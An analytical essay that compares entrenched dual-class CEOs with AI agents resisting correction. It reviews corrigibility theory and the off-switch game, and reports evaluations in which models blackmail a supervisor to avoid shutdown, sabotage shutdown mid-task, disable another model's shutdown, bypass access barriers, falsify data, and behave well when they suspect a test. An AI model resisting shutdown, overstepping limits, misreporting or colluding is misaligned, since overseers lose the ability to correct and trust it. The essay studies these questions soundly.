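If high-vote shares make chief executives hard to remove, those who hold them should stay longer, especially after bad results. Aran and colleagues tested this on American companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 and were backed by venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies. They found 79 in which insiders held high-vote shares, matched each with two similar single-class companies, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

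| | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's average share of the votes at listing | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Venture capital investors' average share of the votes | 37% | 43% |
| Median time until the chief executive left | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Left because of a sale, liquidation or delisting | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned, or the board replaced them | 38% | 39% |

Chief executives of dual-class companies stayed in their jobs longer than those of single-class companies, but only because fewer of their companies were sold or delisted. Boards replaced them, or they resigned, about as often. A dual-class company's chief executive was about four times as likely to leave in the year after its share returns ranked in the bottom fifth as in the year after they ranked in the top fifth. Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance caused 66% of departures at dual-class companies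 and 59% at single-class companies.

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −46 to +56 points for that seven-point difference. More importantly, most of these chief executives could not have refused to leave. Only 11 of the 79 had a majority of the votes, and the median wedge was 2.1 points, because venture capital investors often held high-vote shares too. Departures were more common where those investors had more votes, which agrees with what Denis and colleagues found about large outside shareholders in 1997. Chief executives with more votes seemed to leave less often, but the relation was not statistically significant.

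Some powerful founders have stepped down even when they could have stayed. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) describes cases in which financial, legal and personal pressures, often amplified by public opinion and employees' feelings, persuaded them to leave.

A founder can also leave the top job without giving up control. When the ride-hailing company Lyft listed in 2019, its two founders held shares with 20 votes each and together had about 48% of the votes. One of them, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive four years later and became chair of the board. Aran and colleagues suggest that this difference between leaving the job and losing control helps explain their results. A founder who hands over daily management can keep her high-vote shares, but she loses them if the company is sold, so she has more reason to resist a sale than to resist stepping down.

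Adams and Ferreira study a much larger sample, 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. They estimate that in the ten years after listing, the original chief executive serves 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 years at a single-class one. Founders serve about seven weeks longer at dual-class companies, with a confidence interval from six months less to nine months more. Their method does not count the sale of a company as a removal, so it would miss the one difference that Aran and colleagues found.

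The same method shows that founders serve 1.1 years longer than other chief executives. Long tenure therefore seems to be linked more to being a founder than to having special shares, which fits Morck and colleagues' argument about founders.

### Protection for long projects

Defenders of dual-class shares accept that the shares protect founders, and argue that this is useful because outside investors may not understand an ambitious project and may dismiss the founder before it has had time to succeed. In a 2012 model by Chemmanur and Jiao, a founder knows her own ability better than investors do. She chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If investors can remove her before the more valuable project shows results, she may choose the quick one.

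Suppose the quick project would add $60 million to the company's value and the long one $100 million. Suppose also that there is an even chance that shareholders will replace the founder halfway through the long project, and that her successor would abandon it before it added any value. The long project is then worth $50 million on average, so she chooses the quick one. With secure control she would choose the long one, which would add $40 million more than the quick one.

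The same votes would protect an incompetent founder. If replacing her would have added $80 million, protecting her costs the company that amount. With these invented numbers, protection is worthwhile on average only if more than two-thirds of protected founders are able. Chemmanur and Jiao predict that founders with strong reputations will choose dual-class shares in industries where long projects are most valuable.

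Some of the evidence fits. Dual-class companies rose from about 10% of US listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and Adams and Ferreira find that the recent ones are concentrated among technology companies still run by their founders. Aran and colleagues cite studies in which dual-class companies spend more on research and innovate more. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies. Only dual-class companies with a founder under 49 in management had this advantage.

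The tenure figures weaken this defence. If boards replace dual-class chief executives after poor results about as readily as they replace others, the special shares are not giving most founders the extra time the defence assumes. The shares may still protect a project from a buyer who would cancel it, since dual-class companies are sold less often.

Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) developed another theory, in which separating votes from cash-flow rights can make control easier to transfer. In an ordinary company, a bidder may have to buy a founder's large block of shares. She knows more than the bidder about what they are worth, and may hold out for so much that a sensible deal fails. If a few high-vote shares are enough for control, the bidder can buy fewer shares from her, and a disagreement over price is less likely to stop the deal. The argument works best when the founder wants the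 most capable manager to run the company. A founder who values the position for its own sake may still refuse to sell.

### Companies choose their share structure

Founders and early investors negotiate the share structure before a company lists, so dual-class companies differ from others in more than their votes. If investors are competing to buy a company's shares, it can get both a high price and extra votes for its founder. Its high Q would then come from investors' enthusiasm rather than the founder's extra votes.

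Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this kind of bargaining, which Adams and Ferreira review. Founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 3% of American listings in 1994–2006 and 19% in 2017–2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money available, since a founder who can raise money privately doesn't have to list on unfavourable terms.

Selection could also hide an effect of votes on removal. A founder who expects trouble with her investors has the most reason to ask for protection. If high-vote shares cut her chance of dismissal from 20% a year to 10%, and an ordinary chief executive's chance is also 10%, a comparison will show no difference. Aran and colleagues recognise this problem. Matching companies by size and industry does not remove it, because nobody can observe what the founder expected.

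The types of companies that choose dual-class shares have also changed. Those in *Extreme Governance* were often family businesses and media companies, while recent adopters are mostly technology companies. Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that founding families held the high-vote shares in 89% of the dual-class companies they studied, so comparing dual-class companies with ordinary ones partly means comparing family businesses with others.

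### When control outlasts the financial stake

The advantage that Cremers and colleagues found at listing shrank as the companies aged, and from the seventh year the dual-class companies had a Q about 0.2 lower than their matches. Over the first eight years, insiders' average cash-flow rights fell from 44% to 34%, while the average wedge grew from 15 to 23 points. Insiders' share of the votes, which is the sum of the two, therefore fell only from about 59% to 57%, even though they had sold a good part of their financial stake.

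In years seven and eight, the lower values were concentrated in companies whose wedge had widened. Votes alone cannot easily explain this, because insiders had a majority from the start, when the companies were worth more than their matches. A large financial stake cannot explain it either, because value fell as the stake shrank. The pattern fits managers who cannot be outvoted and who bear less and less of the cost of their decisions. It also fits founders whose ideas had gone out of date, since age and the wedge increase together.

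Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar change with age among 920 American dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. The young companies were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but as they matured, their profit margins, productivity and innovation deteriorated relative to those companies. Share prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies announced that they would introduce dual-class shares, but fell when mature companies did the same. Prices rose by 4.4% when mature companies announced that they would return to equal votes. Companies choose when to make such announcements, so investors may have been reacting to other news that the announcements implied.

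Dual-class companies made up half the value of the Brussels stock market in 1930, and in 1934 the Belgian parliament abolished the structure. Insiders lost votes but kept their cash-flow rights, which is close to the experiment that studies of managerial ownership usually lack. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted unequal votes some time after their founding, and fell slightly at those that had started with them. Extra votes apparently harmed outside shareholders only in the first group. Adams and Ferreira warn that the study does not allow for every company having received the news at the same time. Its results are therefore probably less certain than they look.

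Taking votes from insiders seems to help only some companies, and giving them more does not always do harm. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 established American companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Over the next three years, insiders' share of the cash-flow rights fell by 5 percentage points and their share of the votes rose by 13 points. Buyers still acquired about half of these companies by 2004, the same proportion as among similar single-class companies. Where insiders had sold at least 2% of the company, profits rose and the business took more risk, as one would expect if insiders had been too cautious with so much of their own money in it. Before the switch, however, the largest shareholders already held 47% of the shares on average, so most of them were already hard to remove.

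The dual-class studies give little reason to think that the financial stake causes the harm, except through the caution it can produce. Among insiders who already have control, a larger stake generally goes with higher firm value. The power to refuse removal is the more likely cause, but it seems to do the most damage when the insiders who hold it no longer have much of a financial stake. The evidence that votes reduce value is weaker than the evidence that cash-flow rights raise it. The clearest sign that votes protect managers is that fewer of their companies are sold. The evidence that their boards stop replacing them is less clear.

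## How a growing stake could lead an AI agent to resist correction

A manager who buys shares gets both a financial interest in the firm and votes. AI agents, which can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, own no shares, and the people who build and use them can give them a motive and power separately. Some scholars already apply the economics of principals and agents to these systems, as Kolt (2026) does in *Governing AI Agents*. There does not seem to be a literature comparing AI agents with entrenched managers specifically, so the comparison has to draw on research into why an AI agent might resist correction. Correction means anything the people responsible for an agent do to retrain, redirect, restrict or replace it, or to shut it down.

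### Three kinds of stake

Suppose a timber company uses an AI agent to manage a forest that will not be ready to cut for 30 years. The agent could have a stake in the forest in three senses.

An AI agent's developers may have tied its training reward to long-run results. For example, the agent might manage a simulated forest and be scored by the value of the timber after 30 simulated years. Training then makes the agent more likely to act in ways that scored well. The agent cannot save or spend this score, and the scoring may stop once the company puts the agent to work. A chief executive's shares, by contrast, go on paying her for as long as she holds them.

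The agent may also have learned a long-run goal, so that it chooses actions for their effect on the timber 30 years from now. Training on long-run rewards could produce such a goal, but it might only produce good habits, such as thinning young trees. A long-run goal could also appear without long-run rewards. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses "beyond-episode goals", which concern outcomes after the period that training rewards. An agent has such a goal if each training run covers one simulated year and it still acts for the sake of the timber in year 30. The goal might be a by-product of training, or training might reinforce it because it gives the agent a reason to perform well.

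Finally, the company may let the agent hold resources or authority, such as a bank account, the power to sign contracts with loggers, or the administrator's password for the computers it runs on. These don't make the agent care more about the timber, but they make it better able to get its way. ("Care" and similar words describe how the agent chooses between actions, and imply nothing about feelings.)

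An AI agent's long-run goal is roughly comparable to a manager's cash-flow rights, and its authority to her votes. The training reward matters mainly through the goal it gives the agent. As with dual-class shares, motive and power can be separate, since an agent may care a great deal about the forest but control nothing. In practice they will often grow together, because an agent with a 30-year project needs a budget.

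### Why a long-run goal gives a reason to avoid correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from an agent that picks whatever action best serves its current goal. That goal is usually better served if the agent keeps pursuing it. If the company retrains the forest agent to protect birds, there will be less timber, so the agent's timber goal gives it a reason to resist the retraining. This holds even if the agent understands that the company wanted the birds protected all along, because it still judges the retraining by its current goal.

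An AI agent that is meant to grow timber can have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot grow timber once it is off. Some people have argued that an AI would have no such reason unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself, but this agent's reason comes from its task and requires no instinct for survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes up this point.

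An agent has a reason to resist correction only if its goal concerns what happens afterward. An agent that cares only about today's score loses nothing if its developers retrain it tonight, but one that cares about timber in 30 years may lose a lot. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold above which a misaligned agent does better by confronting humans than by complying. The threshold depends on the chance of shutdown, the agent's losses from confrontation and its discount factor, which is how much it values a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now.

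In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. If the agent gets one unit of reward per step while it runs, the risk of shutdown cuts the value of its future from 100 units to about 50. For a more short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, the same risk cuts the value only from 2 units to 1.98.

An AI agent could resist correction covertly. *Scheming AIs* examines whether an AI might perform well in training to gain power later. For example, an agent that manages a forest and has the goal of producing timber might protect birds while its developers were watching, then cut down the nesting trees afterwards. If performing well is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate an agent to do so, and its good performance would not reveal which goal it has.

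### Paying an agent to shut down

Soares and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. The researchers looked for a goal that would make an agent with a shutdown button behave this way, but found none that met all their requirements. A workshop paper by Nayebi (2026) restates these requirements.

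One simple attempt to make an agent accept correction is to reward it for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button, much as a company might offer a manager severance pay. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 to the agent, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can cut that chance to 40% by misleading them, but this reduces the value of normal operation to 98. If shutting down is worth 50 to the agent, it gets 75 on average if it is honest and 78.8 if it misleads them. With these invented numbers, it will mislead them unless shutting down is worth at least 88.

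If the reward for shutdown is too high, the agent gains when somebody presses the button, and it might do harm on purpose to make that happen. Making shutdown worth exactly as much as normal operation removes the incentives to prevent or cause shutdown in this example, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working.

Developers could instead penalise deception. Soares and colleagues expect the agent would then look for ways to mislead its programmers that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist and only lacks the ability, and would rather find a design that never creates that incentive.

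### An agent that is unsure what people want

A manager may accept an outsider's judgement because the outsider knows something she does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this reason for deferring in their off-switch game. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

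Suppose the forest agent has a new planting scheme that will either make or lose the company $10 million. The table shows the average result for three levels of confidence that the scheme is good. In the last column, the supervisor makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the scheme is good or bad.

| Agent's confidence in the scheme | Act without asking | Ask a supervisor who is never wrong | Ask a supervisor who is wrong 20% of the time |
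|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $4.0 million | $7.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 95% | $9.0 million | $9.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 99% | $9.8 million | $9.9 million | $7.9 million |

Asking a supervisor who is never wrong always helps, because she stops only bad schemes, but the gain shrinks from $3 million to $0.1 million as the agent grows more certain that its scheme is good. Asking the fallible supervisor still brings a gain when the agent is 70% sure, but costs $1.5 million when it is 95% sure. In this example, asking her is better than acting without asking only while the agent thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

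Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version. If the agent's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting for the human is

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *p*

Here *r* measures how much the human's chance of allowing the plan rises, on average, as the plan's true value rises. *p* is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive if the human is more likely to allow better plans. If the human's decisions don't depend on the plan's value, *r* is zero and the agent has no reason to wait.

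The size of the stake does not matter in the planting example. If every sum were ten times larger, the agent would still ask in exactly the same cases. But experience could matter a great deal. An agent that has managed the forest well for ten years, and has seen its supervisor reject several good schemes, has reason to trust its own judgment more and hers less. The company may also give it more authority because of that record, so the agent could become more able to avoid correction while having less reason to defer.

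An agent should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Developers also cannot solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more options.

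The game is also limited because the human is the agent's only source of information. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. Later versions of the game put more weight on human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. The forest agent that is 95% sure is still uncertain, yet it would rather not ask the fallible supervisor.

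An agent that is uncertain about its goal can also resist correction, if it is not uncertain about the part its programmers got wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to work out what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging people.

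### When resistance would pay

Disabling the switch costs the robot nothing in the off-switch game, and always works. A real attempt to resist correction could fail, and could be costly even if it succeeded. A simple invented rule allows for both. The agent resists if

*s* × *q* × *D* > *C*

where *s* is the weight it gives to the long-run outcome, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the loss to that outcome that it expects from the correction. Its chance of resisting successfully is *q*, and *C* is what the attempt would cost it. The table shows how high *s* has to be before the agent resists, when *D* is 100.

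| Chance of success (*q*) | Cost of resisting (*C*) | Agent resists if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | never resists |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |

A stronger long-run goal raises *s*, while money, passwords and permissions raise *q*. An agent with *s* = 0.1 accepts correction when its chance of success is 0.1 and resists when it is 0.5, even though its goal has not changed. An agent that has cooperated for years may therefore have done so only because it did not yet expect to gain from resisting.

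If the agent expects the correction to improve the outcome, *D* is negative and resistance would work against the agent's own goal. For example, if the company wants to fix a fault that makes the agent misjudge rainfall, an agent that cares about timber should have more reason to help with the repair the more it cares. A growing stake can therefore lead an agent to accept correction or resist it, depending on what it expects the correction to do.

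The comparison with managers is weakest here. In the earlier example, a manager with 30% of the shares left willingly because her shares gained value along with everyone else's, whoever ran the company. An AI agent's goal may have nothing to do with what its owners want. If the agent values timber and the company wants birds, a replacement that serves the company better is a loss by the agent's own standard. *D* is then positive even though the agent has made no mistake, and any increase in *s* makes resistance more likely. The possible recovery in firm value at very large stakes therefore has a counterpart for AI agents only if they have the right goal.

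Even an agent with the right goal could behave like the manager who was wrong about her successor. Suppose retraining would improve the outcome by 50, but the agent expects it to worsen the outcome by 100. It will resist at the levels of *s* given in the table, and the more it cares about the outcome, the more determined it will be. As with Henry Ford, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether such an agent was mistaken or pursuing something else. Occasionally the agent would be right that the correction was a mistake.

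The rule also assumes that the agent considers resisting. Most employees never work out whether they would gain by sabotaging their replacement, and an agent with well-trained habits of honesty and obedience might not either. Experiments are needed to test whether training can reliably produce such habits.

### Gaps in an agent's instructions

If developers could write down exactly what they wanted, the agent's goal would match theirs and most corrections would be unnecessary. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour, to a contract. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, meaning they do not cover every situation, and reward functions unavoidably have the same fault. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract with an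 AI system would have to define the right action and reward for every possible combination of input and output, of which there are far too many to list.

A manager brings private interests to the job, such as a taste for a grand office, and these can put her in conflict with shareholders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an artificial agent starts with no such interests, and that misalignment with its owners arises because nobody can specify the right reward for every case in advance.

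Suppose the forest agent's developers reward it for timber but forget to include the river's health in the reward. The agent may then spray a pesticide that makes the trees grow faster but poisons the fish. A human forester with an equally incomplete contract would probably not do this, because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in a similar way.

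Until they succeed, people will have to deal with many of the gaps by correcting the agent as problems appear. Shareholders likewise cannot list every decision a chief executive should make, so it matters that they can replace her. A manager or an agent that can block correction is therefore most dangerous in situations that nobody foresaw.

### Giving AI agents property

An AI agent could acquire wealth through its work. Economists use "agency rents" as a measure of what a principal loses when an agent does not do as the principal wants. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* suggests that such rents might allow AI agents to accumulate wealth and influence. If the comparison with managers holds, that seems like a reason to keep AI agents from owning property.

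*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for the opposite policy. It considers future systems that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The law treats an AI as the property of the company that made it, and a company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. The system therefore has a strong reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment will not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

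In one model, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would be too fragile a remedy. The company could still make the AI work for human ends, so the right would only reduce how much humans take. In their main example, it shifts 1,500 to the AI and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better than they would by leaving it alone.

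If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. The AI must receive more than 1,000 for obedience to be worthwhile, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. An AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money, especially if they expected the AI to become more powerful later.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, eliminating the other side brings a single gain of 10, while each round of honest trade brings 4, so three rounds bring 12. They would therefore allow AIs to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could start to deter it.

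In the resistance rule, property raises the cost *C*, because the agent could lose its wealth and its trading partners by resisting. But the agent can also use property to pay for the means of resistance, which raises its chance of success, *q*. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.1 chance of success and a cost of 2, so that it resists if *s* is above 0.2. If property raises its chance to 0.5 and its cost to 20, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the agent becomes safer. If the cost rises only to 5, the threshold falls to 0.1. Like an ordinary share, property provides both an incentive and protection, and its effect depends on which grows faster.

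Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, and they suggest banning AIs from buying weapons or political influence. They also argue that an AI would stop gaining from cooperation only if it were so powerful that it could defeat humans with almost no losses or had nothing to gain from trading with them. Even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain from hiring them for routine work, because that would free it to do something more valuable. But this argument fails if AIs run short of something that people also need to survive, such as energy. Trade also does not guarantee peace, because in their model a side that expects an attack still does best to attack.

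More basically, the proposal secures peace partly by having humans give up correcting AIs. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down, retraining or fully controlling a misaligned AI as a human attack, and cooperation means letting it pursue its own goals. That may be the best bargain available with an AI that people can no longer control, but if they can still correct the AI, they give up the kind of power that shareholders lose when a manager becomes entrenched. Yet Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights before AIs become dangerous, because giving something up would signal that humans mean to cooperate.

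They concede that granting AIs rights early might create a point of no return, because people could find it hard to agree to remove AIs that had become part of everyday economic life. They answer that if AIs did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, people would unite and override the AIs' rights. That is plausible for a sudden disaster, but less so for a slow decline. Over several years, dual-class companies lost their early advantage while their insiders kept control. An AI agent that owned a business and employed thousands of people could similarly do its job a little worse each year without giving anyone a clear occasion to remove it.

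## What tests of AI models show about resistance to replacement

Economists cannot randomly assign ownership stakes to managers and see who becomes hard to remove, but researchers can put an AI model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. In the best-known tests, researchers run large language models as agents in simulated companies or on simulated computers, then announce a shutdown or a replacement.

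### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues tested models for Anthropic, which develops Claude. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the scenario that attracted most attention. Claude 4 could work out from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), misconduct of this kind appeared across 16 major models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

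Lynch and colleagues varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Either could trigger harmful conduct. A conflict of goals gives an agent an obvious reason to resist. It is harder to explain why some models also resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only trigger. This could be a sign of self-preservation, or the model might have doubted that its successor would do the job as well, just as a manager can wrongly doubt her own successor.

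The experiment shows what models may do under pressure, but not how often they do it in ordinary work. The scenarios made harmful conduct necessary to pursue the goal, and they combined evidence of an affair with a shutdown plan, which would rarely occur together in a real office. Thorstad notes that everyone involved, including Lynch and colleagues, acknowledges that the evidence on shutdown resistance is still very limited.

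### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of Palisade Research, ran a simpler test, with no secrets to exploit, in which they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

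When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The results may differ because Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions.

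Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that unclear instructions explain much of this behaviour. The model is told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which comes first. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
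| Shutdown notice arrives mid-task without warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions make shutdown the top priority and explain how to comply | 100% |
| Same instructions, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

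The 7% looks worse than it is, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its results. A model that scored 100% over 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well, even in the team's version of the test.

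Some failures may have occurred because models treated the shutdown as a puzzle. In a third of Gemini's failures without advance warning, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. With advance warning, failures were rarer, but 89% of them included such reasoning.

A commenter on the post objected that the team had explained the behaviour without making it less worrying. The commenter argued that the model resisted because a shutdown would have stopped it finishing the task, that the same reasoning would lead an agent with almost any goal to resist, and that clear instructions only outweighed that reasoning. The commenter also expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that the model was reasoning about one particular task, and that this is not evidence of a general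 tendency to preserve itself.

They disagree more about what the result predicts than about what happened. The last row of the table supports both of them, since the model stopped resisting once a shutdown could no longer keep it from finishing the task. An agent would behave this way if it resisted only for the sake of something that comes after the correction. For the same reason, the version with the newer model reveals little about entrenchment. The instructions already gave shutdown priority over the maths, and the model had no task that continued after the session. The result is evidence against a strong survival drive, but it doesn't show how an agent with a 30-year project would react to its successor.

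### Turning the goal up

If a stronger goal leads to more resistance, a model should resist more when its instructions stress how much the goal matters. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that, without language emphasising the goal, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

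Of these tests, this one comes closest to varying the stake, and its result is in the direction that the comparison with managers suggests. However, it has only two settings, so it cannot show whether resistance rises steadily, jumps at some point or eventually falls again. The emphasis also came from a sentence in the prompt, which can be deleted. A goal that a model learned in training might be harder to remove.

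Models sometimes interfere with a shutdown even when their prompts do not emphasise a goal. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown, and one of the researchers, Song, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of good relations. This is not evidence of entrenchment in the usual sense, because the model was not protecting itself, but it matters to a company that plans to have one AI agent supervise the replacement of another.

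None of these experiments appears to have measured resistance at several sizes of stake, varied how far into the future a model's goal reached, or compared models trained on long-run results with models trained in other ways. A one-week replication of the shutdown test, published by BlueDot Impact, lists higher stakes and more pressure to finish the task as things to try next, to see whether resistance would return even with clear instructions.

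### The models of 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Newer models do better on related tests, though many of those tests are about limits on what a model may do, not about replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test below, the model could get further with its task by ignoring a limit.

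| Conduct at the highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |

These results are somewhat encouraging, because an agent that ignores a barrier to finish a task might ignore a shutdown order for the same reason. But OpenAI warns that a zero in a test does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, and the second row shows that Astra does not always respect limits.

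The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. As in the shutdown test, clearer instructions prevented most of the bad conduct, though this time not all of it. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. A company that relies on an agent to ask first would therefore need to make sure a person responds to its requests.

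Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. This suggests that Astra's conduct depended partly on the expected effect of the falsification.

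Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' did, so developers may find it harder to tell why a model complied.

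Anthropic reports a similar improvement in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It says its September model has the best scores of any model so far on an audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and is much less likely than recent models to go beyond the limits it has been given. Anthropic also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the tests still have limits. An overall score combines many kinds of conduct, so it could improve even if the model's response to replacement did not change.

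Evidence from real use is useful because it doesn't depend on a staged scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in security tests. It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

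Some researchers ask models about being retired. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to it and newer ones much less so. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training may instead have changed the answers and little else. In either case, a model's statements about its retirement are weak evidence of what it would do to prevent it.

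### An experiment with several stakes

To test the comparison with managers, researchers could give copies of one model different stakes and different powers. Suppose they train agents to manage a forest for 30 simulated years, on computers with no connection to real systems. They could score each training run as

(1 − *w*) × the company's yearly ratings + *w* × the value of the timber in year 30

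with both parts on a scale from 0 to 100. Five values of *w*, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, would provide five levels of long-run reward. Several copies at each level would show how much the results depend on luck in training.

Because a high *w* might produce only good habits, the researchers would need to measure each agent's stake separately. They could have each agent choose between a better rating this year and more timber in year 30, when it expects no correction, and measure how much of one it gives up for the other. To study the effect of time span, they could keep *w* the same and score the timber in year 5 instead.

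They would vary permissions separately. One agent might only give advice, another might spend a budget, a third might also sign contracts, and a fourth might also administer the computers it runs on. Testing all 20 combinations of stake and permissions would be better than varying one at a time, though that would be simpler. If agents weigh their stake against their chance of success, extra permissions should make a big difference only to those that care about the timber.

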